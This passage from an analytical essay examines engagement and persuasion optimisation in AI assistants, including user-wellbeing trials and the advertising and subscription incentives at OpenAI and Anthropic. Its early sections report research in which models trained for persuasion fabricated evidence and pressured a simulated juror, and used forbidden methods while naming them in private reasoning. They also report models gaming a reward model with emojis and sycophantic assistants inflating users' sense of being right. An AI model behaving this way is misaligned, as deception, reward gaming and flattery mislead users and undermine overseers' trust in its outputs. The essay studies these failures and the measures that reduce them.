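Later work has put models under more pressure to persuade and checked their claims more carefully. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and a larger model played a juror. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor was rewarded essentially for how much the juror's estimated probability of convicting had risen. Because the evidence was fixed, the researchers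 could check whether the prosecutor had invented any.

When the juror started at a 10% chance of convicting, the model went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six after 100 steps of training. The average rise in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The fabrication carried over to tasks outside the training, including one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house.

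Logical argument was associated with larger changes in belief, as were misrepresentation and pressure on the juror. The reward didn't distinguish between these methods, and the model moved towards whichever was easiest for it to use. Training also made the models worse at recognising which claims were false, especially when they played the prosecutor, so some of the fabrication wasn't lying in the ordinary sense.

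Other results from this year are less consistent. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) finds strategic deception in simulated bargaining and warns about agents that companies train for financial gain. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in deception. The training used half as many steps as Wei and colleagues did and adjusted only a small set of parameters added to the model, so it may have been too weak to show an effect.

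A model's behavior can also get worse without further training. *LCO* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement, and toxicity increased in 50% to 80% of the runs. The test used old models, such as GPT-4.

### What happened with real users

Nie and colleagues give the fullest account of training a model for engagement on real conversations, and most of the changes they report are undramatic. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, while lecturing and needless refusals became less common. An early version scored 50.5% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68% for the model it came from.

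The pressure was too strong in the twelfth version. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. But the number of people engaging with the characters hardly changed, and those who did engage used them 2.9% less. The model had learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of pleasing users, partly by overusing emojis. On conversations from Meta's own testers, the reward model scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have served as a warning. Meta has since aimed to keep the figure for real users' prompts below 65%.

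Removing a bad incentive didn't always stop the behaviour it encouraged. In one experiment, the researchers deleted emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis couldn't raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

These findings are only limited evidence that the simulated experiments exaggerate the danger. Real users produced cheerful characters rather than deceptive ones, but Nie and colleagues list no measure of flattery or deception in replies. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta AI on hearts, also warn that a reward model for hearts would mainly capture positive tone if used alone. A harmful pattern that affected 2% of users could easily be invisible in averages like these.

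### From small models to commercial assistants

Real people may be less or more vulnerable than simulated ones. El and Zou point out that people can use outside knowledge to penalise invented facts, which a simulated shopper may not notice. But some people are lonely or in crisis, and a simulation may capture this badly.

The effect of model size is also unclear. These researchers trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and a more capable model has more ways to persuade someone, both honest and dishonest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the conflict between agreeing with users and being accurate gets worse as models get smarter. The memory experiments with college students offer slight evidence against this, since a profile made no significant difference to the newest model, GPT 5.1.

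The bigger difference between these experiments and a commercial assistant is the reward. Williams and colleagues trained until the users' ratings stopped rising, and Wei and colleagues at first rewarded almost nothing but persuasion. A commercial assistant is also rewarded for accuracy and safety, and its maker can stop training early. In the bicycle example, that corresponds to a smaller w and a larger β, which together could keep the teaser rare. But companies can misjudge the balance, as OpenAI did with its HH update. The simulated experiments are therefore better evidence of how a reward changes a model's behavior than of how much it would change ChatGPT's.

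### What reduced the harm

Instructions helped least. When Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor model a list of acceptable and unacceptable methods, it used 6% to 14% fewer of the unacceptable ones at first, but the effect faded during training. The model could list the forbidden methods in its private reasoning and then use them anyway. Training it on clean examples beforehand had a larger effect, but that also faded when the model was rewarded only for persuasion.

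Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable method that a judge model found. With the stubborn juror, the prosecutor could gain at most 0.9, so using three kinds would cancel out even a complete success. The penalty cut the use of unacceptable methods by more than half, and by 60% to 72% if the model had first learned from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. Threats and other forms of pressure fell more than false claims did.

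Penalizing dishonesty reduced the gains in persuasion. With the penalty but no clean examples, training improved persuasion by only about 27%, compared with gains without the penalty of roughly 75% in the smaller model and more than 100% in the larger one. A company that used the penalty could lose sales to one that didn't. The same judge supplied the penalty and measured the result, so some of the improvement may come from methods that the judge doesn't detect, as happened with the filter in the booking test.

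Training taught the model to recognise its own fabrications nearly perfectly, but it used about as many unacceptable methods as before.

Shapira and colleagues derive a narrower correction, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Of all the models that meet this condition, the one trained with their penalty is closest to the model the company would otherwise have trained, so it should lose as little as possible of the training's intended benefit. The method requires a way to detect agreement, and it does not remove sycophancy already present in the starting model.

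Another option is to reward honesty directly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, training on examples chosen for honesty made the model lie less often. *LCO* found that constraints could keep tweets from becoming more toxic without losing the gains in engagement, so the trade-off isn't always as severe as it was in the courtroom.

All these methods judge what the model writes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes tracking what happens to users over time, such as whether they lose skills, and turning the results into limits or rewards for training. Such a reward could penalise an assistant that people enjoy using but that leaves them less able to manage without it. But the measurements would take months to collect, and the reward would still be a proxy that a model could learn to exploit.

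## Does a user's return show that the assistant helped?

Companies that track return visits can argue that people come back to an assistant because it helps them, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks return visits by day, week and month, and takes them as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Later that year, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries the same reason for tracking return visits.

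There are good reasons to treat a user's return as a sign that the assistant helped. Suppose someone needs two minutes to understand a letter from the tax office, then returns a month later with a question about a lease. That person would look like a good customer if judged by return, but not by time spent. Days often pass before people decide to return, so a charming reply has less influence on the decision. People also abandon tools that keep failing, at least when they notice the failures.

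A user's return is a good sign that the assistant helped only if people it helped are more likely to come back than people it didn't. In an invented example, version A of an assistant solves the problems of 80 users in 100 and version B solves those of 50, and 40% of the people they help return within a month with a new problem. If only 20% of the others return, A keeps 36 users and B keeps 30, so the better version has higher retention. But if half of the others come back to try again, A keeps 42 and B keeps 45, so the worse version has higher retention. A programmer whose code still won't run may switch to a rival assistant, while someone with a chronic illness and no doctor nearby may keep asking even if the answers don't help.

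### When use rises and benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

The model divides each user into two decision-makers. The considered self decides whether to open the app and wants a limited amount of what the app offers. The impulsive self reacts to each item, and if an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

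Let v be the average value of an item to the considered self, and W the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough and gains nothing more. The impulsive self pulls the user on to the next item with probability p, called "moreishness" in the paper.

A visit then has two stages. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the person gains v − W from each. The second is an overrun of p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W, because the person gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding the two stages gives

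benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all, and both quantities are zero.

In an assistant, an item could be one exchange of messages. The table uses invented numbers, with W = 1 and v = 1.5, so the user gains half a point from each exchange they want.

| Version | q | p | Exchanges per visit | Benefit per visit | Does the user come back? |
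|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| More useful | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Very tempting | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Too tempting | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | No |

A company that measured the length of visits couldn't tell the more useful version from the more tempting one. Return visits wouldn't help either, because the user comes back to both, and even to the very tempting version, which gives them only a fifth of the original benefit. In this model, a return shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much. If the company makes the assistant slightly more tempting than that, the user quits abruptly after using it more than ever.

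Retention would give an earlier warning in a real population, because some people have better alternatives than others. A person with W at 1.1, for example, would return to the first three versions but stop using the very tempting one. An A/B test with enough users could detect some of the harm as a fall in retention, even while the remaining users' visits got longer. This is a good reason to prefer retention to time spent.

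A tempting reply may also be more valuable, so temptation isn't always bad for the user. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.5 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55 and a visit lasts about six exchanges. As p rises further to about 0.87, visits lengthen to about 12 exchanges and the user gains nothing from them. The user's benefit therefore rises and then falls as visits get longer, and the company can't tell from their length alone when it has passed the best point.

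Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The problem arises because the platform infers what people want from what they do, so good intentions at OpenAI wouldn't solve it.

The model fits feeds better than it fits assistants, because people usually have to type something to continue a chat. But an assistant can propose the next step. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which people followed the assistant's suggestion quadrupled over the period it covered. Some of those suggestions may have saved people from having to work out what to ask, and others may have kept them chatting after they had what they needed.

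### What the OpenAI and MIT trial randomised

The best-known data on use and wellbeing comes from a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a topic condition (personal, impersonal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences).

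| Comparison | Randomised? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes | People used the voices for longer. At equal daily use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users |
| Personal topics or free choice | Yes | At equal daily use, people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| More or less time per day | No | People who spent more time were lonelier, saw others less and showed more dependence and problematic use |
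| Chatbot or no chatbot | No such comparison | Unknown |

In the clearest randomised result, people with the expressive voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users, so changing how the product communicated was enough to increase use by about 40%.

The other randomised comparisons are less reliable than they look because they hold daily use equal. Text users averaged less than five minutes a day and voice users averaged more, so a comparison at five minutes is between relatively keen text users and relatively reluctant voice users. This undoes some of the randomisation. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it for longer.

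OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* states that its results on heavy use are correlations, because the researchers did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT heavily. They allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonely used ChatGPT more. Events during the month could still explain the link. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without the ChatGPT use causing the loneliness.

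Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused the changes.

The trial also can't test OpenAI's argument about users returning, because participants were told to start a conversation every day. It is evidence against treating long sessions as a sign of benefit, but OpenAI says it doesn't treat them that way.

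In a parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) automatically analysed more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Among heavy users of voice mode, the most emotionally expressive were also more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. A group this small would barely affect an average return rate, whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them.

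### Can people tell when an assistant has helped?

Kleinberg's model makes retention look like a more reliable sign of help by assuming that the considered self correctly estimates what a visit is worth. That estimate is hard to make when the user wants advice. A person who asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel doesn't know the answer, so they can't easily judge the reply.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two experiments on this question with 1,604 people. The version published in Science under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model told to treat their behaviour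 as justified or to one told to treat it as unjustified. The table shows how ratings from people with the agreeing assistant differed from those of people with the disapproving one.

| What participants rated | Difference with the agreeing assistant |
|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% |
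| Trust in the assistant's competence | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

A company that chose between these assistants by satisfaction, trust or intention to return would pick the one that agreed with users, even though it left them less willing to repair their relationships.

Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel justified. The other two experiments used invented situations based on Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Agreement had a larger effect there, raising people's belief that they were in the right by 43% and 62%. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People rated the supposed human more highly, but agreement affected their judgement about equally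 whether they thought the author was a human or an AI.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, but they measured what people said they would do rather than whether they came back. OpenAI's A/B test provides some evidence about actual returns. Users came back more often to HH, a flattering model, but HH also differed from the alternatives in other ways.

A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral assistant. People may have disliked an assistant that condemned them as much as they enjoyed one that took their side, and the comparison can't separate the two reactions.

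In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

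Throughout the study, people with the agreeing assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. By the end, the agreeing group felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with others, and their general emotional wellbeing was no different from the neutral group's.

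A fifth of a point is a small loss, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. The contrast between ratings and life outcomes matters more for judging retention. For three weeks, people rated the agreeing assistant higher after their conversations, while broader measures of their lives showed no gain or a slight loss.

A separate experiment with 1,099 people is a reason for caution about the results of Cheng and colleagues. After a single conversation about a conflict, people with an agreeing assistant blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than people with a neutral assistant. The two papers don't contradict each other, because blaming someone isn't the same as refusing to apologise. But some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving assistant.

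Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the agreeing assistant. They were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it was the most objective. People can therefore prefer an assistant for reasons other than the quality of its help, and may know that they are doing so.

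### Why people come back

Some people return because an assistant does useful work. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* covers a study of posts by people who wanted OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. About 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% showed an emotional attachment. One user credited the model with saving them from anxiety and depression. An outsider can't verify that, but emotional attachment doesn't rule out benefit.

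Paper Notes' *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* summarises a study of 137,000 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts by subject and checked whether trends changed around 12 model releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about personal attachment to it both began to increase after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers calculated that a monitoring system could have detected the increase in October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew HH.

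The posts about therapy fit OpenAI's defence fairly well. They were nearly 12 times as likely as the average post to describe ChatGPT improving someone's life. Posts about AI companions were about three times as likely as average to do so, and were also twice as likely as average to complain that the product had got worse.

At least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional use, although it accounts for only 1.9% of all use according to OpenAI. Reddit posters are not typical users, and they post what seems worth telling. OpenAI also introduced GPT-4o alongside new memory features, so the study can't show that the model itself caused the trend.

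These posts don't show how people fared over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the researchers linked to less interaction with people. This study comes closer than the three-week trial to testing what continued use means, because 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. But most of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to continue or stop. They corrected for the dropouts statistically, which helps only if their model of who dropped out is right. The result also concerns companionship and may not apply to someone who opens ChatGPT every morning to check a spreadsheet.

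Some evidence is more favourable. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and Ramos, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks, including 89 who were encouraged to use an assistant for social and emotional conversations. That group became more comfortable using AI to seek personal help and manage stress. Comfort with asking for help can be valuable in itself, especially to people who would otherwise ask nobody, but it doesn't show that the help reduced the group's stress.

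### Better measures of benefit

Recommender companies have the same problem, and some have moved from clicks to slower measures. Google and LinkedIn have tuned their feeds for measures such as retention, and OpenAI's Sora app occasionally asked people about their wellbeing. In Kleinberg's model, retention is a better measure than clicks because the considered self decides whether to open the app. But retention still doesn't show whether the benefit was large or small.

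An experiment that takes a product away can show whether it was helping people. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies that induced people to stop using social media. These people didn't appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If their return visits had proved that social media helped them, they should have been worse off without it.

A company could run a similar test on an assistant by paying randomly chosen users to go without it for a month. The company would have to measure both how happy they were and how well they managed the tasks they normally bring to the assistant, because a person who loses a good source of tax advice may be just as happy but pay more tax.

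Surveys are cheaper, but their results depend on the questions and the timing. Cheng and Ibrahim both found that people give flattering assistants higher ratings right after a conversation, so a survey at that point has the same weakness as a thumbs up. In a survey sent a few weeks later, users could report whether the repair had lasted or the quarrel had ended. Many people wouldn't answer, and some would credit the assistant with things that would have happened anyway, but someone whose bicycle was squealing again would be unlikely to report that the repair had worked.

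Assistant users, unlike feed users, usually explain what they want, so software could sort their return visits into new problems and repeated attempts at old ones. In the example with versions A and B, B had higher retention when half of the people it had failed came back. Counting only those who returned with a new problem would give 32 users for A and 20 for B, putting A, the better version, first. This method would work well for code, forms and repairs but badly for relationship advice, because an assistant that encouraged someone to quarrel with one friend after another would appear to be solving a series of new problems.

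*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes judging an assistant's emotional support by whether people keep their ability to cope and whether their reliance on the assistant stays within limits. Researchers would assess single replies, whole conversations, long-term use, and how that use ends. By this standard, a person who learned to handle their anxiety and stopped using the assistant could count as a success, even though a retention figure would record them only as a lost user.

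## Which business pressures favour engagement, and which work against it?

When a user stops needing an assistant and leaves, the company's loss depends on who was paying. OpenAI listed four sources of income in August 2026: adverts, consumer subscriptions, services for businesses, and charges to developers based on how much they use its models. Businesses pay by subscription, by use or by a mixture of the two, so the three incentives to compare are those created by advertising, subscriptions and usage charges.

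### What one more message is worth

Every extra message costs the company computing power, whoever is paying. If advertisers pay by the click, the expected gain from the message is

gain = s · k · b − c

where s is the share of replies that carry an advert, k the chance that the user clicks on it, b the price of a click and c the computing cost. Suppose c is half a cent. In a chat about choosing a laptop, half the replies carry an advert, 2% of users click on it and a click costs $4, which makes 4 cents a message. In a chat about dinner, one reply in five carries an advert, 1% click and a click costs $3. All these numbers are assumed, as are the others in the table.

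| Who pays | Income from an extra message | Gain after computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser, in a chat about a laptop | 4.0 cents | +3.5 cents |
| Advertiser, in a chat about dinner | 0.6 cents | +0.1 cents |
| Nobody, in a free chat about a poem with no adverts | 0 | −0.5 cents |
| Subscriber on a flat monthly fee | 0 | −0.5 cents |
| Business charged 1 cent a message | 1.0 cent | +0.5 cents |

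Four messages about a laptop earn the company 14 cents, while forty messages about a poem lose it 20 cents. A company that depends on advertising therefore has more reason to want conversations with users who are close to buying something than to want long conversations. OpenAI's advertisers already buy on this basis, and by the end of August most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as purchases. A social media feed works differently, because another minute of scrolling makes room for more adverts and costs the platform very little.

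The company can't know when someone will want a laptop, though, so it also has a reason to want people back. Suppose every visit lasts four messages and is about either a laptop or a poem. An extra visit then makes money on average only if more than one visit in eight is about a laptop. Only about 2% of ChatGPT conversations ask for product or service recommendations, so the company would lose money on a typical regular user unless it also put adverts in ordinary conversations like the one about dinner. It therefore has an incentive to keep adding adverts to more kinds of chats.

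Flat-fee subscriptions reward retention too, so they reward heavier use when it makes people renew. Extra messages add cost but no revenue, and the most profitable subscriber would pay every month without opening the app, but few people do that for long. If a share r of subscribers renews each month, the average subscription lasts 1/(1 − r) months, which is 10 months when 90% renew and 12.5 when 92% do. Suppose the fee is $20 and a subscriber's messages cost $3 a month. The higher renewal rate raises the value of a subscriber from $170 to about $212. If achieving it required each subscriber to send 200 more messages a month, at an extra $1 a month, the subscriber would still be worth $200. OpenAI's Go plan charges a fee and carries adverts, so it combines the incentives of subscriptions and advertising.

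A company that charges by use earns money from every message, whatever the topic. It would gain if its agent took forty steps on a job that needed twenty. But the customer gets a bill and can compare it with the work done.

That check fails when the customer profits from engagement. In 2020, OpenAI supplied its model to Replika, an app in which people create AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their companions and that OpenAI's staff argued over whether to keep supplying the app. Some employees thought it too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

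Computing cost discourages long, unprofitable chats, but it can also discourage good answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, software called a router decided which ChatGPT questions went to slower reasoning models. The share of free users who got a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7%. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users, pointing to user feedback. According to a source cited by The Decoder, the router was expensive and had reduced the number of daily active users, because reasoning models can take minutes to reply. Engagement and cost both favoured the quicker model in this case, even for questions that a slower one would have answered better.

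### Growth targets at OpenAI

OpenAI set usage targets for ChatGPT before it had any adverts there. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

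A company can reach a target like that by making its product faster, launching it in more countries or making it more flattering, and the target doesn't favour any of these. Turley's diagnosis is more troubling because it connects weak growth with a model that OpenAI had deliberately made less validating a few months earlier, and a team that accepts this diagnosis will be tempted to reverse the change.

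Other accounts also link ChatGPT's growth to the warmth of its models. OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but had only 910 million early in 2026. The Information traced the slowdown to GPT-5, which some users found colder than GPT-4o and less of an advance than they had expected. OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had since recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer. They had an interest in reporting a recovery, and the new versions differed from GPT-5 in more than tone. ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users in late July, seven months after its target date, according to Palazzolo and Woo in The Information.

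Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. The subscriber cancellation rate also remained a challenge, which gives a business built mainly on subscriptions a direct reason to work on retention.

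Advertising has grown quickly from nothing. On 31 August, OpenAI announced that adverts in ChatGPT had reached a run rate of $1 billion a year. A run rate is the income from a recent period scaled up to twelve months, so $250 million in one month is a run rate of $3 billion. Before the holiday season, the run rate was $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said it was $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day that fell on 30 November.

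Brands spend heavily on adverts around Cyber Monday, so the latest figure may not last. If adverts earned revenue at a rate of $2 billion a year for 51 weeks and $3 billion a year for one, they would bring in about $2.02 billion over the year. The earlier doubling, from $1 billion to $2 billion in about three months, is better evidence of growth because it happened before the peak.

Adverts still make up only about 6% of OpenAI's total run rate, as calculated in Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). The total was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months before and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a report cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI wouldn't comment on how it calculates the run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right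 When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as income from current subscriptions plus projected usage charges for a year, so part of it is a forecast.

OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. A company in this position will want more from the part of its business that is growing. When reporters asked about the stalled total, its spokesman brought up advertising, which he said was "scaling rapidly".

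### The dispute over adverts

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned in the week its advert trial began. She gave her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished. She worries that advertising based on what people have told ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She says people have told it about their illnesses, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She doesn't think adverts are unethical, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

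She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the business creates "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cites Facebook as a precedent. In its early years it promised that users would control their data and vote on policy changes, but it later abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that some changes had made private information public, although Facebook had presented them as giving users more control.

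Hitzig also suggested that OpenAI's principles were already eroding, since the company reportedly optimised for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. There is evidence for part of this, since OpenAI considered return visits when it chose HH and set a target for daily users in Code Orange. But HH came ten months before the first advert, and Code Orange came four months before it. OpenAI may have had advertising in mind by then, but the need to keep subscribers and stay ahead of Google is enough to explain both.

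Anthropic, which makes most of its money from businesses, promised in *Claude is a space to think* that its assistant would stay free of adverts. It gave the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertising income would explore causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom, while one with advertising income would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Anthropic argued that even adverts kept separate from the answer would give it an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

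The calculation above supports only some of this. Adverts sold by the click reward return visits, but time spent is worth little unless the extra messages bring someone closer to a purchase. Subscriptions, which Anthropic sells, also reward return visits, so its statement that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong. However, a company without adverts does lack a financial reason to prefer a conversation about mattresses to one about drinking less coffee. Anthropic also left open the possibility of changing its policy, saying that it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

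It made the same point less soberly in its Super Bowl commercials. In one, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack, and the trainer, speaking like a chatbot, slips a plug for insoles into the advice. Sam Altman replied that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's main principle for adverts rules out such plugs. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) prints his reply in full. He was right that OpenAI doesn't do this, since it puts its adverts below the answer. Hitzig's prediction, however, was about what later adverts would look like.

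Altman's more important argument was about access. He wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the whole United States. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) reports that Friar had made a similar case for adverts at Davos in January, saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity and not only "humanity who can pay". Altman had been less keen in 2024, when he called the combination of adverts and AI "uniquely unsettling".

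Access is a serious concern because only about one user in twelve pays, and the top plans of the three main assistants cost $200 to $250 a month. So far, though, adverts cover only a small part of the cost. Roughly 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying. Advertising revenue of $3 billion a year is about $2.70 for each of them, or 23 cents a month, which would pay for about 45 messages at the assumed half a cent per message. That might be enough for someone who asks a question or two a day, but not for someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening.

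Hitzig thinks AI companies don't have to choose between running adverts and excluding people who can't pay. One of her alternatives is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. On the latest figures, a surcharge of a little over 6% on everything else OpenAI sells would bring in as much as its adverts do. The rate would have to be higher if only some customers paid it, and higher still to match what OpenAI hopes adverts will earn in future. A rival that added no surcharge could also undercut OpenAI. The American levy that Hitzig cites as a precedent, which keeps phone and broadband affordable in rural areas, avoids this problem because every telecoms carrier has to contribute.

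### What happened to search and social media

Google's founders, then doctoral students, predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) that search engines funded by adverts would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

In their own prototype, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money for phone adverts would have had trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's home page when someone typed the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advert linked to its name, which it wouldn't have needed if the search had worked. The better a search engine is, the fewer adverts people need to find what they want. Likewise,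 if an assistant such as ChatGPT names the right enchilada kit in its answer, few people will need the advert below it.

Brin and Page didn't expect the market to solve the problem. A search engine called OpenText, which reportedly sold the top places in its results, did not survive the uproar that followed. But they thought people would probably tolerate subtler bias, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher, because even experts find it hard to judge a search engine. They concluded that there should be a transparent search engine run by academics. Their own project became Google, which makes most of its money from adverts.

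It is hard to tell whether their prediction came true. The airline's case is a single anecdote, and the missing home page could have been an ordinary fault. A proper test would have people rate search results saved over many years, without knowing which year each came from. It would also need a search engine without adverts for comparison, because results could also have worsened as the web filled with pages written to rank well.

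The evidence on whether companies later drift from their promises is more indirect. The Markup found signs that Amazon's search favoured its own brands, and Google has loosened its rule on Gmail and adverts. Facebook kept allowing fraudulent adverts after it knew they were causing harm, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation cited in NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). These cases make it plausible that commercial promises weaken under pressure, but none of them measures whether adverts made ordinary search results worse.

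OpenAI's first year partly fits the pattern, because the company dropped its rule of showing the most relevant advert first but kept adverts out of the answers. NYU Stern doubts that advertisers will stay content with a labelled box beside an answer that people trust more than the advert.

After OpenAI announced its first billion, John Battelle, who wrote about Google's rise in *The Search*, wrote *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026). He concluded that OpenAI isn't repeating their growth, although it clearly hopes to. ChatGPT's incentives are closer to Google's than to Facebook's, because its users arrive with a question and the valuable moment is just before they buy. Facebook is the better precedent for what people reveal about themselves.

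### Trust, rivals, business customers and lawsuits

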